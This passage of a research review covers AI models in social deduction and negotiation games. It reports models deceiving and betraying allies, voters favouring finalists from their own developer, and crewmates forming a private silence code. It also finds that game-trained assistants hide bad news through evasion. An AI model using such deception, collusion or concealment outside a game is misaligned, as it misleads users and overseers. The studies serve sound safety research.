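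Murphy publishes excerpts from one game that show an alliance from beginning to end. In the first round, ZJLW proposed a pact to XTFR, and they agreed not to vote against each other and to vote together against whoever gave the weakest pitch. XTFR later made a similar pact with PXBB. By the third round, five players were left. QSZX noticed that XTFR and PXBB were using almost the same unusual phrases about what should count against a player, and told the group that this was coordination "pretending to be principle". ZJLW, XTFR and PXBB all voted QSZX out, and each gave the accusation as a reason.

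QSZX also had an ally. Their pact not to attack each other kept them from voting against each other, but they split their votes between two opponents and so were not an effective voting bloc. QSZX's ally went out next, leaving only the three players linked by pacts. XTFR and PXBB then voted out ZJLW, who had proposed XTFR's first alliance. In its final speech, XTFR presented this betrayal as proof that it put its rules above its friendships, but PXBB won.

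One game can't show how often pacts last this long. All 999 game logs are public, so researchers could count how many first-round pacts survive each round and check whether players who break them get fewer votes at the end.

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often players keep their promises. They used a small version of the board game Risk in which four players fight over twelve territories. Each player has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions. Only some of these goals clash, so part of the skill is finding a partner whose goal is compatible. Once per turn, a player can start a private talk of up to eight messages with one opponent. Players can also put troops on an opponent's territory, which gives them something concrete to promise.

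Six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI kept about 70% of what they had agreed to. A separate model read the negotiations along with the initiator's private reasoning and judged that players had been deceptive in about one in five negotiations. In one game, the player Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. After Blue betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted its troops for several more turns, then attacked it and won.

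To see which habits help, O'Neill and colleagues gave one player in each game a different instruction or restriction and ran 162 games for each.

| Change to one player | Games won | Promises kept | Negotiations with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% |
| May not negotiate | 12.3% | – | – |
| Stay with one partner | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% |
| Bargain aggressively | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
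| Ask for troops | 30.9% | 69.6% | 22.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% |

A player who stayed with one partner was more honest and reliable, but seemed to win less often. A player told to deceive did so in four times as many negotiations, yet still kept 62% of its promises. Most of the extra deception must therefore have involved misleading partners about plans or interests rather than breaking explicit agreements.

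None of the differences in win rates would remain significant under a strict correction for five comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.01. Their p-values range from 0.013 to 0.10. The overall pattern still makes sense, since the player who couldn't negotiate did worst and those who demanded more did better. However, it applies only to opponents who accept bad deals, and the advantage would presumably shrink if every player bargained hard and lied.

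#### People at the same table

O'Neill and colleagues also had 40 students and university staff play 82 games, each against three models. People won 41.5% of these games. Models in the same starting positions won 22.0% on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, won 44.6%.

People bargained harder than the models. They accepted 56.3% of their deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the average model, though this difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The difference from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accepted 79.8% without a counteroffer, is much clearer. People promised troops in about 6% of deals, while the models did so in 38%. Models reached a deal in 94% of their negotiations. People did so less often, in 73.5% according to the detailed table or 83.5% according to the text.

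People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the average model kept 70.2%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43), although the abstract describes people as significantly less reliable partners than the models. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 77.7%, was clearly more reliable than people. Even so, it was deceptive in 31% of its negotiations.

The models' eagerness to make deals may come partly from their prompts. The tool for private talks is called "collude", and its description includes advice to form alliances and propose mutually beneficial deals. A model that agrees to nearly everything could be following that advice. An easy way to test this would be to rename the tool and remove the advice.

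### Favouring one's own model or developer

An alliance can also rest on something the players share from the start, such as their developer. The final vote in Agent Island is a good test of this, because eliminated players can no longer win and are free to vote for whomever they like. Murphy tested whether voters favoured the finalist from their own developer in games where the two finalists came from different developers, adjusting for how popular each developer's finalists were with everyone else.

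Voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The preference was strongest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. It was 10.4 points for Google's models, 7.5 for xAI's and 3.7 for Anthropic's, but none of these three estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero.

An effect of this size would seldom decide a game by itself. If the other four voters choose at random, the fifth vote matters only when they split two against two, which happens 37.5% of the time. One voter from the finalist's own developer would add about 3 percentage points to the finalist's chance of winning, or 6 if both are OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games (45%), while an average player would win one in seven. Favouritism may have helped it, but is unlikely to explain most of its lead.

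The voting result causes a problem for the ranking. Murphy gives each model $i$ a skill $\lambda_i$ and assumes that it wins with probability $\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$, where the sum runs over all seven players. This formula accounts for how strong the opponents are but not for who made them. Murphy acknowledges that the voting result contradicts this assumption.

The players were anonymous, so voters can't have seen which developer made each finalist, but they may have recognised a familiar style. Voters and finalists built on similar models may also have had similar ideas of what makes a good pitch, in which case the voters would favour those finalists without recognising them. Or similar models may have got along and become allies earlier in the game, then rewarded their allies with votes. Having a different model reword the finalists' speeches, as Li and colleagues did in Werewolf,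 would help separate the effect of style from the other explanations. Researchers could also check the logs to see whether models from one developer seek each other out for private talks more often after the first round, once they have heard each other speak.

#### When players know what they are

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues told models who was who instead of leaving them to guess. Groups of 9 to 25 agents played two games in which everyone wins or loses together, so no agent gains anything by supporting its own kind. In Leader Election, at least three quarters of the group must vote for the same leader. In Exclusion, the group votes members out, by roughly a two-thirds majority, until only a few are left. Every round, each agent votes and sends its vote with a short message to two others of its choice.

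Del Giudice and colleagues measured how often an agent adopted a vote that another had sent it, and used a program to group the agents into clusters whose members tended to agree. They then compared the clusters with the agents' labels on a scale where about 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

| What agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
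| No labels | true models | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True model names | true models | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled model names | names shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled model names | true models | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

The groups split along whatever names they saw, even when the names were false. Colours such as teal and coral had the same effect, so a model's reputation can't be the cause. In the shuffled games, the splits matched the true models most closely in groups of nine where the shuffling had to give all members of one model the same false name.

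Across both games, groups with true labels took about 30% more rounds and generated about 55% more text, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The labels also hurt groups that had to elect a leader whose answer to a difficult science question would count for everyone.

Del Giudice and colleagues call this factionalism, but it need not reflect loyalty. These games have no right answer, so agents can use a label as a convenient way to agree. Exclusion encourages this because the group succeeds once it is as small as the smallest family, so "keep only the teal ones" can work unless the coral agents propose the opposite. Checking whether agents give up their own label once another has a clear majority would help distinguish a stubborn faction from a failed attempt at coordination.

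The experiment was about labels, but it also tests whether copies of the same model group together. Each family consisted of a single model, so a balanced group of nine had three copies of each of three models. Without labels, the copies did not clearly cluster. They could in principle have recognised each other, because each model found its own copies' messages slightly more predictable than those of other models, but they didn't appear to act on this.

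This is the most direct evidence here on whether copies of one model favour each other, and it suggests that they don't unless something reveals which players are their copies. But these were open models with about 20 to 35 billion parameters, and no player could win by favouring a copy. A preference as weak as the one in Agent Island might also not produce visible clusters. Agent Island has real competition and anonymous players, but it never puts two copies of the same model in one game. In Liar's Bar, the larger models' partner choices were apparently also between different models.

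The results suggest that a better test should vary whether players can see each other's model names. Two copies of a model could play Agent Island with five other models, with real names shown in some games, false names in others and no names in the rest. If the names were hidden and the copies still made more pacts with each other than either made with equally strong outsiders, and kept them longer, they would be recognising each other from their behaviour. If they did so only when the names were visible, a harness could prevent most of this favouritism by using pseudonyms.

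## Training models on the games

In the games described so far, playing did not change the models' weights (the numbers that training sets). In reinforcement learning, a training program has a model act many times and adjusts its weights to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

Social skills are hard to train this way because somebody has to judge how well a conversation went, and researchers usually leave that to another language model. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such judges are expensive and unreliable, and that a model can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses instead of improving. Werewolf needs no judge, because the program can give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

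### The trouble with rewarding only wins

Suppose Carla, the Seer, correctly accuses Ana, but the village exiles Emma and loses. Training on that loss makes the model less likely to repeat Carla's accusation in future games. Similarly, a win would reinforce a foolish vote by Hugo. These errors average out over enough games, but that requires generating a lot of text, because each game takes many turns and yields only one number to train on.

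Winning may also be a poor measure of skill. *MINDGAMES* (2026), an account of the NeurIPS competition by its organisers and entrants, warns that the Mafia rankings may reflect who survived other players' invalid moves as much as who played well. A model trained on such games might learn little more than how to format its answers correctly.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained one player in each of six games while the others stayed fixed, with a reward based only on winning or losing. In Werewolf, the trained player's win rate peaked at about 88% but ended near 38%. In Avalon it rose from about 23% to 39%, and in Spyfall it hardly changed. By contrast, a model trained only as Avalon's Assassin, who can still win at the end by naming Merlin, improved steadily and learned to say little until the final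 guess. Most of its reward depended on that guess, so training was unlikely to credit the wrong action.

Self-play adds further problems. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a single model play everyone in a conversation, with Werewolf as one of the settings. Their method handles the late reward by dividing credit first among a player's turns and then among the words of each turn. But one team wins every game of Werewolf however badly both play, so a model's average reward against itself can't show whether it is improving. Copies that learn together may also settle on signals that players outside the training wouldn't understand.

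### A learned choice among proposals

An early method, from October 2023, left the language model itself untrained. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, a different team from the one that had GPT-3.5 play Werewolf, noticed that GPT-4 could reason correctly and still act badly. In 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, it always concluded that it should choose at random, yet it clearly favoured rock. Their Werewolf agent therefore separates proposing an action from choosing one:

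1. The language model guesses every player's role and rates their reliability from 1 to 10. It treats statements by players rated above 6 as probably true and the rest as probably false.
2. It proposes several strategically different actions, such as different speeches or different people to vote for.
3. A much smaller network gives each proposal a probability, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities.

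Only the small network learns from wins and losses. It trained by playing with and against earlier versions of itself and language models with fixed playing styles. Jin and colleagues' policy for choosing discussion tactics works similarly.

The small network removed some of the language model's obvious habits. Without it, the model playing a werewolf tended to kill Player 0 on the first night, which a Doctor could exploit. The trained agent chose its victims almost evenly. When two players claimed to be the Seer, villagers without the network abstained 69% of the time, while trained villagers abstained much less often.

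Xu and colleagues then recruited 160 people for seven-player games. One seat went to a person, a trained agent or a language model without the learned choice, and the other six went either to people or to trained agents. The table shows how often the player in that one seat won.

| Player in the seat | Village, with six people | Werewolf, with six people | Village, with six agents | Werewolf, with six agents |
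|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the learned choice | 29% | 54% | 25% | 61% |
| Trained agent | 36% | 67% | 30% | 70% |
| Person | 38% | 66% | 28% | 67% |

The trained agent outperformed the untrained model in all four columns. The claim that it plays at human level is less certain. Each figure comes from 100 games, so a true difference of more than ten points between the agent and a person could easily have gone unnoticed. The seventh player also wins or loses with a team, which further hides differences in skill. People knew which players were AI, so they may have treated the agents differently.

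The test does show that the agent could play with people, even though it had never trained with them. Its speeches came from an ordinary language model, so it could not invent a private language.

A successor, *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025), groups free-form speech by purpose and trains agents over those groups. The werewolves' groups became more distinct over successive rounds of training, and agents learned strategies such as defending teammates and bluffing. Agents trained this way can therefore learn when to protect an ally as well as how to survive alone.

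### Separate rewards for listening and speaking

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a text version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. They gave players feedback long before the game ended. Before the discussion and after each message, they asked every living crewmate whom it would vote for and recorded the probability it gave to the real impostor.

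The first extra signal trains listening. It penalizes a crewmate by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the crewmate assigns to the real impostor. The penalty is 1.61 at 20% and 0.22 at 80%. The program has a record of who the impostor is, so it can correct a crewmate's belief even when the vote goes wrong.

The second signal rewards a speaker for changing what crewmates believe:

$$r=B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}},$$

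where $B$ is the sum of the living crewmates' probabilities for the real impostor. If Emma's message moves Farid from 20% to 50% and Grace from 30% to 40%, and nobody else changes their mind, Emma earns 0.4. An impostor in training gets the same amount with the opposite sign, so it earns reward by leading the crew away from the truth.

The untrained model won less than 20% of games. When trained with both the listening and speaking signals, the crew won about twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from the listening signal. Crewmates who had learned to listen already shared their suspicions, so the speaking signal added little. After several rounds in which impostors trained against the crew, the crew still won 51% to 56% of games.

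When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates at the same time, the crew sometimes found a much easier way to win, which was to stay silent during the discussion and vote for whoever spoke. The impostor had not learned to stay silent, so it spoke, and the crew won nearly every game.

The crewmates used silence as a password and treated speech as proof of guilt. Carminati and colleagues rule out such passwords by letting the hidden team know the majority's strategy in advance. An impostor who knew the silence convention would keep quiet, and a new crewmate who didn't know it would be voted out. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this convention by keeping one crewmate's weights fixed during training. That crewmate kept talking, so the others could no longer assume that anyone who spoke was an impostor.

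The crewmates also learned to lie. They often made up evidence against the real impostor, because the speaking reward depends on whether listeners end up suspecting the right player, not on whether the message is true. A reward for persuading people of the truth can therefore encourage deception. Sarkar and colleagues consider the crewmates' lying potentially dangerous outside the game.

Zhang and colleagues later combined similar rewards, for identifying hidden roles and for moving other players' votes, and trained all the village players together. In nine-player Werewolf, their village won 72% to 96% of its 100 games against each of nine other models. But copies of the trained model filled every village seat, so they might have recognised each other by style. Replacing one copy with an outside player would show whether the skill works with unfamiliar teammates.

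Zhang and colleagues also report better ratings from blinded human evaluators. However, some of these ratings seem to have come from a language model, because a later check refers to an evaluator that overlapped with one of the opponents, Qwen3.7-Plus.

### From 33% to 81%

He et al., whose lead author also led the SOCIALGYM study, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on three games and kept three others for testing. They based the reward only on the result of the game, apart from a penalty for unreadable output.

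The training games were Werewolf, Undercover and Insider. In Insider, players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word that one of them already knows, then try to identify that player. The held-out games were Spyfall, The Resistance and Chameleon. In Chameleon, all players see 16 words, and everyone except one player, the Chameleon, knows which word is secret. Everyone gives a one-word clue, then votes on who the Chameleon is. The Chameleon wins by escaping the vote or, if caught, by naming the secret word.

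The first stage was imitation. Qwen3-4B learned to reproduce the winning side's turns from 292 games played by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. In the second stage it controlled one seat, unchanging copies of the imitation model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other team. The program took 36 starting positions at a time and played each one eight times. Game $i$ of the eight then counted as

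$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If the model wins two of the eight games, each win counts +1.73 and each loss −0.58. If it wins all eight, they all count zero, because that position was probably easy. Comparing games from the same position removes the luck of the deal, although the model's teammates can still win or lose a game for it.

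He and colleagues tested each version as a whole team against Gemma-3-27B, in 360 games of each kind.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wins, training games | Wins, held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with a strategy guide by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 reinforcement updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 reinforcement updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |

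Imitation helped only in the games the model had practised, while reinforcement learning also helped in games held out of training. The main run's best score on the held-out games was 54.4%, but He and colleagues chose that stopping point using the same games. A repeat of the run scored 81.4% on the training games but only 38.1% on the held-out games after 180 updates. Ten runs with a lighter version of the method averaged 45.8% on the held-out games after 240 updates. The usual gain over imitation on held-out games is therefore probably closer to 6 points than to 15.

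These results seem to conflict with the erratic training that Zhang and colleagues saw when they rewarded only wins. The imitation stage and the repeated starting positions may explain the difference, but neither study tested each one separately.

Training one seat also worked better than training several. When the model controlled its whole team during training, it did as well as the one-seat model in the training games but reached only about 47% in the held-out games. Self-play reached 43% and then started producing endless text. Fixed teammates may have prevented private conventions, as Sarkar and colleagues' fixed crewmate did. But these teammates were earlier versions of the same model, and the tests again filled the whole team with copies of the model.

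Over all six games, the majority side's win rate rose from 44% after imitation to 61% against Gemma-3-27B, and from 41% to 57% against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had never faced in training. The hidden side's win rate rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, so the model had apparently learned to fool Gemma in particular.

### Villagers who repeat their Seer

The surviving trained villagers all chose the same target in 64% of votes, up from 35% after imitation. In 37 of 60 games they all voted for a werewolf on the first day, and they won 36 of those games. They often agreed by copying each other's words.

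In one game, the Seer, Michelle, reported that Donald was a villager. She added that Kathleen and Laura were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted", which she found suspicious, and said she was leaning towards voting for them. Donald, Jeffrey and Shirley repeated the accusation word for word, so Shirley referred to herself in the third person. All four voted for Kathleen, who was a werewolf, and the village won.

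This is ordinary coordination between teammates, and it is useful because it keeps the villagers from scattering their votes. But the repeated speeches added no evidence. Four players made the same accusation, and only Michelle had given a reason.

Following the Seer could produce most of the first-day success without any further reasoning. Ignoring the night kill, the Seer finds a werewolf among the five other players with probability 2/5. If she clears a villager instead, two of the remaining four are werewolves, so even a random choice among them is right half the time:

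$$\frac{2}{5}+\frac{3}{5}\times\frac{1}{2}=70\%.$$

The trained villagers won 37 of 60 games (62%). They could have done so by completely trusting a player who claimed to be the Seer, as long as the claim was true. A werewolf who claimed to be the Seer first might get the same support for a false accusation.

In the held-out game Chameleon, the copying helped the other side. Kathleen gave the clue "wool", and Jeffrey, the Chameleon, gave "wool" too. Donald then argued that Laura's clue, "south", was a huge outlier, and Jeffrey repeated the argument almost exactly. All five players voted for Laura, an innocent citizen, so she must have voted for herself. Jeffrey won, but he had no ally, so he was imitating the other players rather than cooperating with them.

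Careful opponents should not have taken Jeffrey's clue as evidence that he knew the secret, because anyone can repeat a word. Copying is an unreliable way for villagers to recognise each other for the same reason. It may separate trained villagers from werewolves who don't copy, but a werewolf can repeat a public sentence as easily as a villager can. The majority side's success against Qwen3.8-27B doesn't show whether the villagers used copying in this way, since the signal would work against any opponent that hadn't learned to copy.

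The best evidence that copying was a shortcut is that later in the same run, the villagers copied less and voted more accurately. He and colleagues counted a speech as a near-copy if its set of words overlapped by at least 60% with that of an earlier speech. Near-copies rose from 19% of speeches after imitation to 52% after 120 updates, then fell to 43% at 180 and 24% at 240. Meanwhile, the share of the villagers' votes in the training games that hit a hidden player rose to 82% at 180 updates and 91% at 240. Copying therefore seems to have been an easy first way to agree on a vote, and the villagers could later coordinate with less of it.

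With longer training, the model developed other rigid habits. It reused the same sentence patterns from game to game, and its hidden players became much worse at the held-out games. As the Chameleon, it won 58 of 60 games after 180 updates but 40 after 240. One Chameleon, after being caught, guessed its own clue, "moo", as the secret word.

The openness the model learned also carried over to Chameleon, where it can help an opponent. A Seer in Werewolf helps the village by reporting an inspection, but a citizen in Chameleon must hint at the secret word without revealing it. Citizens gave the word itself as their clue 5% of the time after imitation and 20% of the time after 180 updates. The rate also rose in all ten lighter runs.

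### Whether deception carries over

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that deception learned in games has almost no use elsewhere. Its examples include an agent for hidden-role games and another for Liar's Poker, and both rely on methods that depend on a game's fixed players and actions. The argument is weaker for language models, because the same weights can produce both a werewolf's speech and an assistant's answer to a customer.

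Research on other training data gives some reason for concern that models trained on these games would also deceive outside them. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that mixing as little as 1% of misaligned examples into a model's training data was enough to bring out dishonest behaviour. Those examples did not come from games, however, and a model trained on games might lie only in games, because the prompt makes clear that lying is part of the rules. *Four Bridges* (2026) speculates that deceptive tendencies acquired in training would appear wherever the incentives are similar, but does not test training on games.

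He and colleagues ran a direct test, putting their models through 290 conversations from AI-LieDar in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product. GPT-6-Luna played the person talking to the assistant and judged the assistant's answers.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partly deceptive | Outright false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
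| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 reinforcement updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 reinforcement updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning on the games reduced outright falsehoods, but the model used more concealment and evasion instead. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly, so a test that counted only false statements would have overstated the model's honesty.

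The change resembles what the model learned as a hidden player. Over the 240 updates after imitation training, the share of its speeches that accused someone it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%, while the share that stated facts it knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%. A claim that someone seems suspicious is harder to disprove than a false claim about last night's vote, which other players can check. The model may have carried a preference for deception that is hard to refute into its conversations as an assistant.

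But He and colleagues had no comparison model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on games without deception, so another kind of training might also have made the model more evasive. The trained assistant also took no action on about 4% of its turns, which could affect the scores. The result comes from one small model, and nobody appears to have published a similar test for a frontier model trained on these games.

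It also seems that no one has directly tested whether practice on a hidden team makes a model more willing to collude elsewhere. AI-LieDar can't measure this because its one assistant has no partner. Researchers could offer the secret tools from Liar's Bar to a model before and after it trains as a werewolf, and to a copy trained only as a villager. If only the werewolf-trained copy became more likely to accept them, its experience on the hidden team would be the likely cause.

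## Comparisons with human players

Researchers have studied whether a group of models plays Werewolf as a group of people would, and whether models can read or fool people in mixed games, much less than they have studied games between models. This is partly because human trials are slow and expensive. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025), for example, gives time and cost as the reasons it has none.

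### Persuasive and compliant players

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SOCIALGYM, compared people and models on a single trait in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*. Their scale runs from persuasive players, who push their own view, to compliant players, who listen and adapt.

The researchers measured the trait with 70 questions about decisions in six areas, including negotiation, marketing and everyday choices. The more persuasive answer to each question moves the score toward 100, and the more compliant one moves it toward 0. They adapted ten of the questions from the psychology literature and had twelve models write five each.

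The models' average scores ran from 86.0 for GLM 4 to 94.6 for Kimi K2. Each model scored about the same in five separate attempts, so the questionnaire measures something stable. But all the models scored near the persuasive end of the scale, and the "compliant" ones were only slightly less persuasive than the rest. Twenty people who took an adapted version generally scored lower and differed much more from one another, although several scored 80 to 90 on marketing or presentation.

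He and colleagues then had the models play Werewolf with two werewolves, a Seer, a Witch and four villagers. Each model played 72 games in random roles. Models nearer the compliant end won 39 to 41 games, compared with 29 to 37 for those nearer the persuasive end. They also guessed other players' roles more accurately (44% to 53% of the time, compared with 35% to 42%).

The difference in wins is weak evidence because luck can easily move a total by eight wins in either direction. Ability could also explain the difference. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the study, scored 91.1 on the questionnaire, but if it loses often, it may do so because of poor reasoning rather than pushiness.

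### Which mixtures helped the village

In a further test, He and colleagues fixed who played which role and ran 20 games with each of six line-ups. The table shows the line-ups, which follow from the paper's accuracy figures for each developer and role. The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models were nearer the persuasive end, and the other four were nearer the compliant end.

| Werewolves | Seer and Witch | Village wins |
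|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 | GLM and Doubao | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 | Gemini and Qwen | 90% |
| GLM and Doubao | Claude and DeepSeek | 80% |
| Gemini and Qwen | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 | 75% |
| GLM and Doubao | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 | 55% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | GLM and Doubao | 55% |

He and colleagues conclude that compliance helps werewolves hide, while persuasive werewolves attract suspicion. Across all six line-ups, the more compliant pairs won 22 of 60 games as werewolves and the more persuasive pairs won 9 of 60, a difference that is probably not due to chance.

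The two GPT models may simply have played badly in every important role, which would also explain the table. As werewolves, they nearly always lost. GLM and Doubao won nine of 20 games as werewolves when the GPT models were the Seer and Witch, but only four of 20 when Claude and DeepSeek were. The werewolves were equally compliant both times, so their opponents may have mattered more than their compliance, though with so few games the difference could be luck. A cleaner test would be to tell the same model to be assertive in some games and accommodating in others, much as Fauchard and colleagues changed only a player's goal.

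### One person among seven models

Twelve of the twenty people then played Werewolf, each time with seven models. To qualify, they had to finish the questionnaire in 700 to 1,400 seconds and score at least 35, so the most compliant people could not take part.

The village won 7 of the 10 games in which the person was on its side, compared with 90% of games in He and colleagues' model-only line-up. The werewolves won 8 of the 10 games in which the person was a werewolf, compared with 45% in the corresponding model-only line-up. He and colleagues describe the human results as pointing in the same direction, but ten games per side are too few to establish that.

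The paper also doesn't report whether the more compliant human participants did better, so despite its title, its evidence that compliance predicts results comes only from the models. Because each person played with seven models, the games don't show how a group of humans would play.

The person may also have been easy to spot. In a sample day of discussion, all seven models opened their speeches with one of two stock sentences, one of which was "I will first look at speeches and votes rather than locking in a judgment." The person only claimed to be an uninformed villager and named a suspect. Speeches this uniform also make it hard to see whether a model's manner is persuasive or compliant.

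### Finding werewolves in a transcript

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared whole groups of AI players with whole groups of people. GPT-4o played 35 ten-player games with two werewolves and a free-flowing chat, and 28 human games with similar rules came from an existing collection. GPT-4-Turbo then read each transcript up to a certain day, with any roles revealed during the game removed, and named two suspects.

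The detector named at least one real werewolf in 52% of the model transcripts and 59% of the human ones. Random guessing would have scored 38% and 40%. Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance, especially since they counted the same game again for each additional day. On the fourth day, the detector did better on model transcripts (78%) than on human ones (62.5%), though few games lasted that long.

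Models and people differed far more in how much they talked. An average game between models had 269 messages of 110 words each, or roughly 29,500 words, compared with about 73 messages of 6 words each, or roughly 430 words, in a game between people. GPT-4-Turbo had almost 70 times as much text to work with in the model games but still did slightly worse on them. The model werewolves may have hidden well, but the result would be the same if model villagers sounded as suspicious as the werewolves.

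### Judging what people say

A model that plays with people also has to judge their statements. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,360 statements from recorded games of One Night Ultimate Werewolf. Of these, 819 came from games between novices and 1,541 from YouTube videos of more experienced players.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all the roles and night actions, labelled each statement true, false or neutral based on what the speaker knew at the time. Questions, opinions and guesses counted as neutral. People who checked a fifth of the novice data agreed with 96.6% of Gemini's labels. Twelve models then labelled the same statements without the hidden information.

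The best accuracy was 76.4%, which Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached in the novice games. Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 84.5%, because only 127 of the 819 statements were clearly true or false. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified no lies correctly.

The scores on those 127 statements show the typical errors:

| Model | Correct on true or false statements |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% |
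| GPT-4o | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5% |
| Random choice among the three labels | 33% |

Llama 3 8B did well only because it often answered "true", and it also identified no lies correctly. Most of the other models leaned heavily toward "neutral". Kang and colleagues blame overcautious training and a poor grasp of what other people know. The format may have contributed, since it has no label for "I can't tell", and a model that recognises a factual claim but can't determine whether it is true might choose "neutral" instead.

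Without the earlier conversation, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the true and false statements fell from 39% to 13%. Adding a picture of the scene barely changed the 39% score, and adding information about the face, body and voice together lowered it to 15%. Faces and voices may still contain evidence that this model couldn't use. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

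Kang and colleagues give no score for people attempting the same task, so the benchmark can't show how far models fall short of human players. It does show that experienced players lied in 52% of their role declarations, compared with 19% for novices. A model that can tell when novices are lying could therefore still be easily fooled by experienced players.

### What turn-taking leaves out

In most of these harnesses, players take turns and see only text, so they can't interrupt, hesitate before answering an accusation, or stay conspicuously quiet. People playing in person use all of these behaviors as evidence.

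The speaking format affects results even in games without human players. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes experiments in which Huang and Xiao had groups of 8 to 46 models play Mafia. The groups found hidden opponents more often when everyone made statements at the same time than when nobody spoke, but most of this benefit disappeared when players took turns speaking.

In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) put one agent based on Llama 3.1 8B into each of 21 Mafia games with people. The program repeatedly prompted the agent to either send a message or wait, encouraged it to talk more when it had been quiet, and added a delay to simulate typing. The agent sent about as many messages a day as a person did (4.3 compared with 4.5), with similar gaps between them, and won at a similar rate. Its messages were longer, averaging 10.7 words compared with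 4.2 for people.

After playing, participants guessed which player was the AI, and 59.6% of their guesses were correct. With about seven other players to choose from, random guesses would be right only about 15% of the time, so the agent was recognizable fairly often. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless see the result as a sign that people struggled to find it.

That agent decided whether to speak before it had thought of anything to say. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, reversed the order in a version of Werewolf that allows each player four messages a day:

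1. A new message, or ten seconds of silence, prompts the agent to think of one quick reaction and three more considered remarks.
2. It rates from 1 to 5 how worthwhile each remark would be at that moment, considering its relevance, its strategic value and the risk of revealing a secret.
3. If somebody has addressed the agent, it answers. If the floor is open, it speaks when a considered remark scores at least 4.0. If somebody else should answer, it interrupts only for a score of at least 4.3.
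4. If no considered remark scores high enough, it may make the quick reaction instead or stay silent.

The comparison agent also answered when addressed, but otherwise it normally spoke only when the floor was open, and then with a probability of 30%. Ten people watched replays of five-player games, 30 for each agent, in which every player was a copy of the same agent. On a 7-point scale, they rated the new agent higher for engagement (5.0 compared with 4.3) and timing (3.9 compared with 3.3), but none of the differences was statistically significant. When asked which agent seemed more natural, four people chose the simpler one, three chose the new one and three called it a tie.

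Viewers complained that the simpler agents left long silences and that the new ones ignored direct questions. The new method needed five model calls for each decision instead of two, so its answers could arrive too late. In one game, a werewolf called George started composing a message because nobody was talking. Just 0.2 seconds before the message appeared, another player asked him to explain himself, so the message didn't answer the question. People might mistake this software delay for evasion.

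The experiment doesn't isolate timing, because an agent that compares several remarks also says different things. Some viewers found the new agents' arguments better supported. Replaying the same messages with different delays would show the effect of timing alone.

Voice and facial expression are harder to restore. *CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a Werewolf agent that takes in video of human players and answers through an animated face. A model turns each video into a transcript and a written description of gestures and expressions, so a subtle hesitation can affect the agent's response only if the description mentions it. The agent chooses its facial expression along with its words, so its face doesn't reveal something by accident, as a nervous person's might.

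### Models with human teammates

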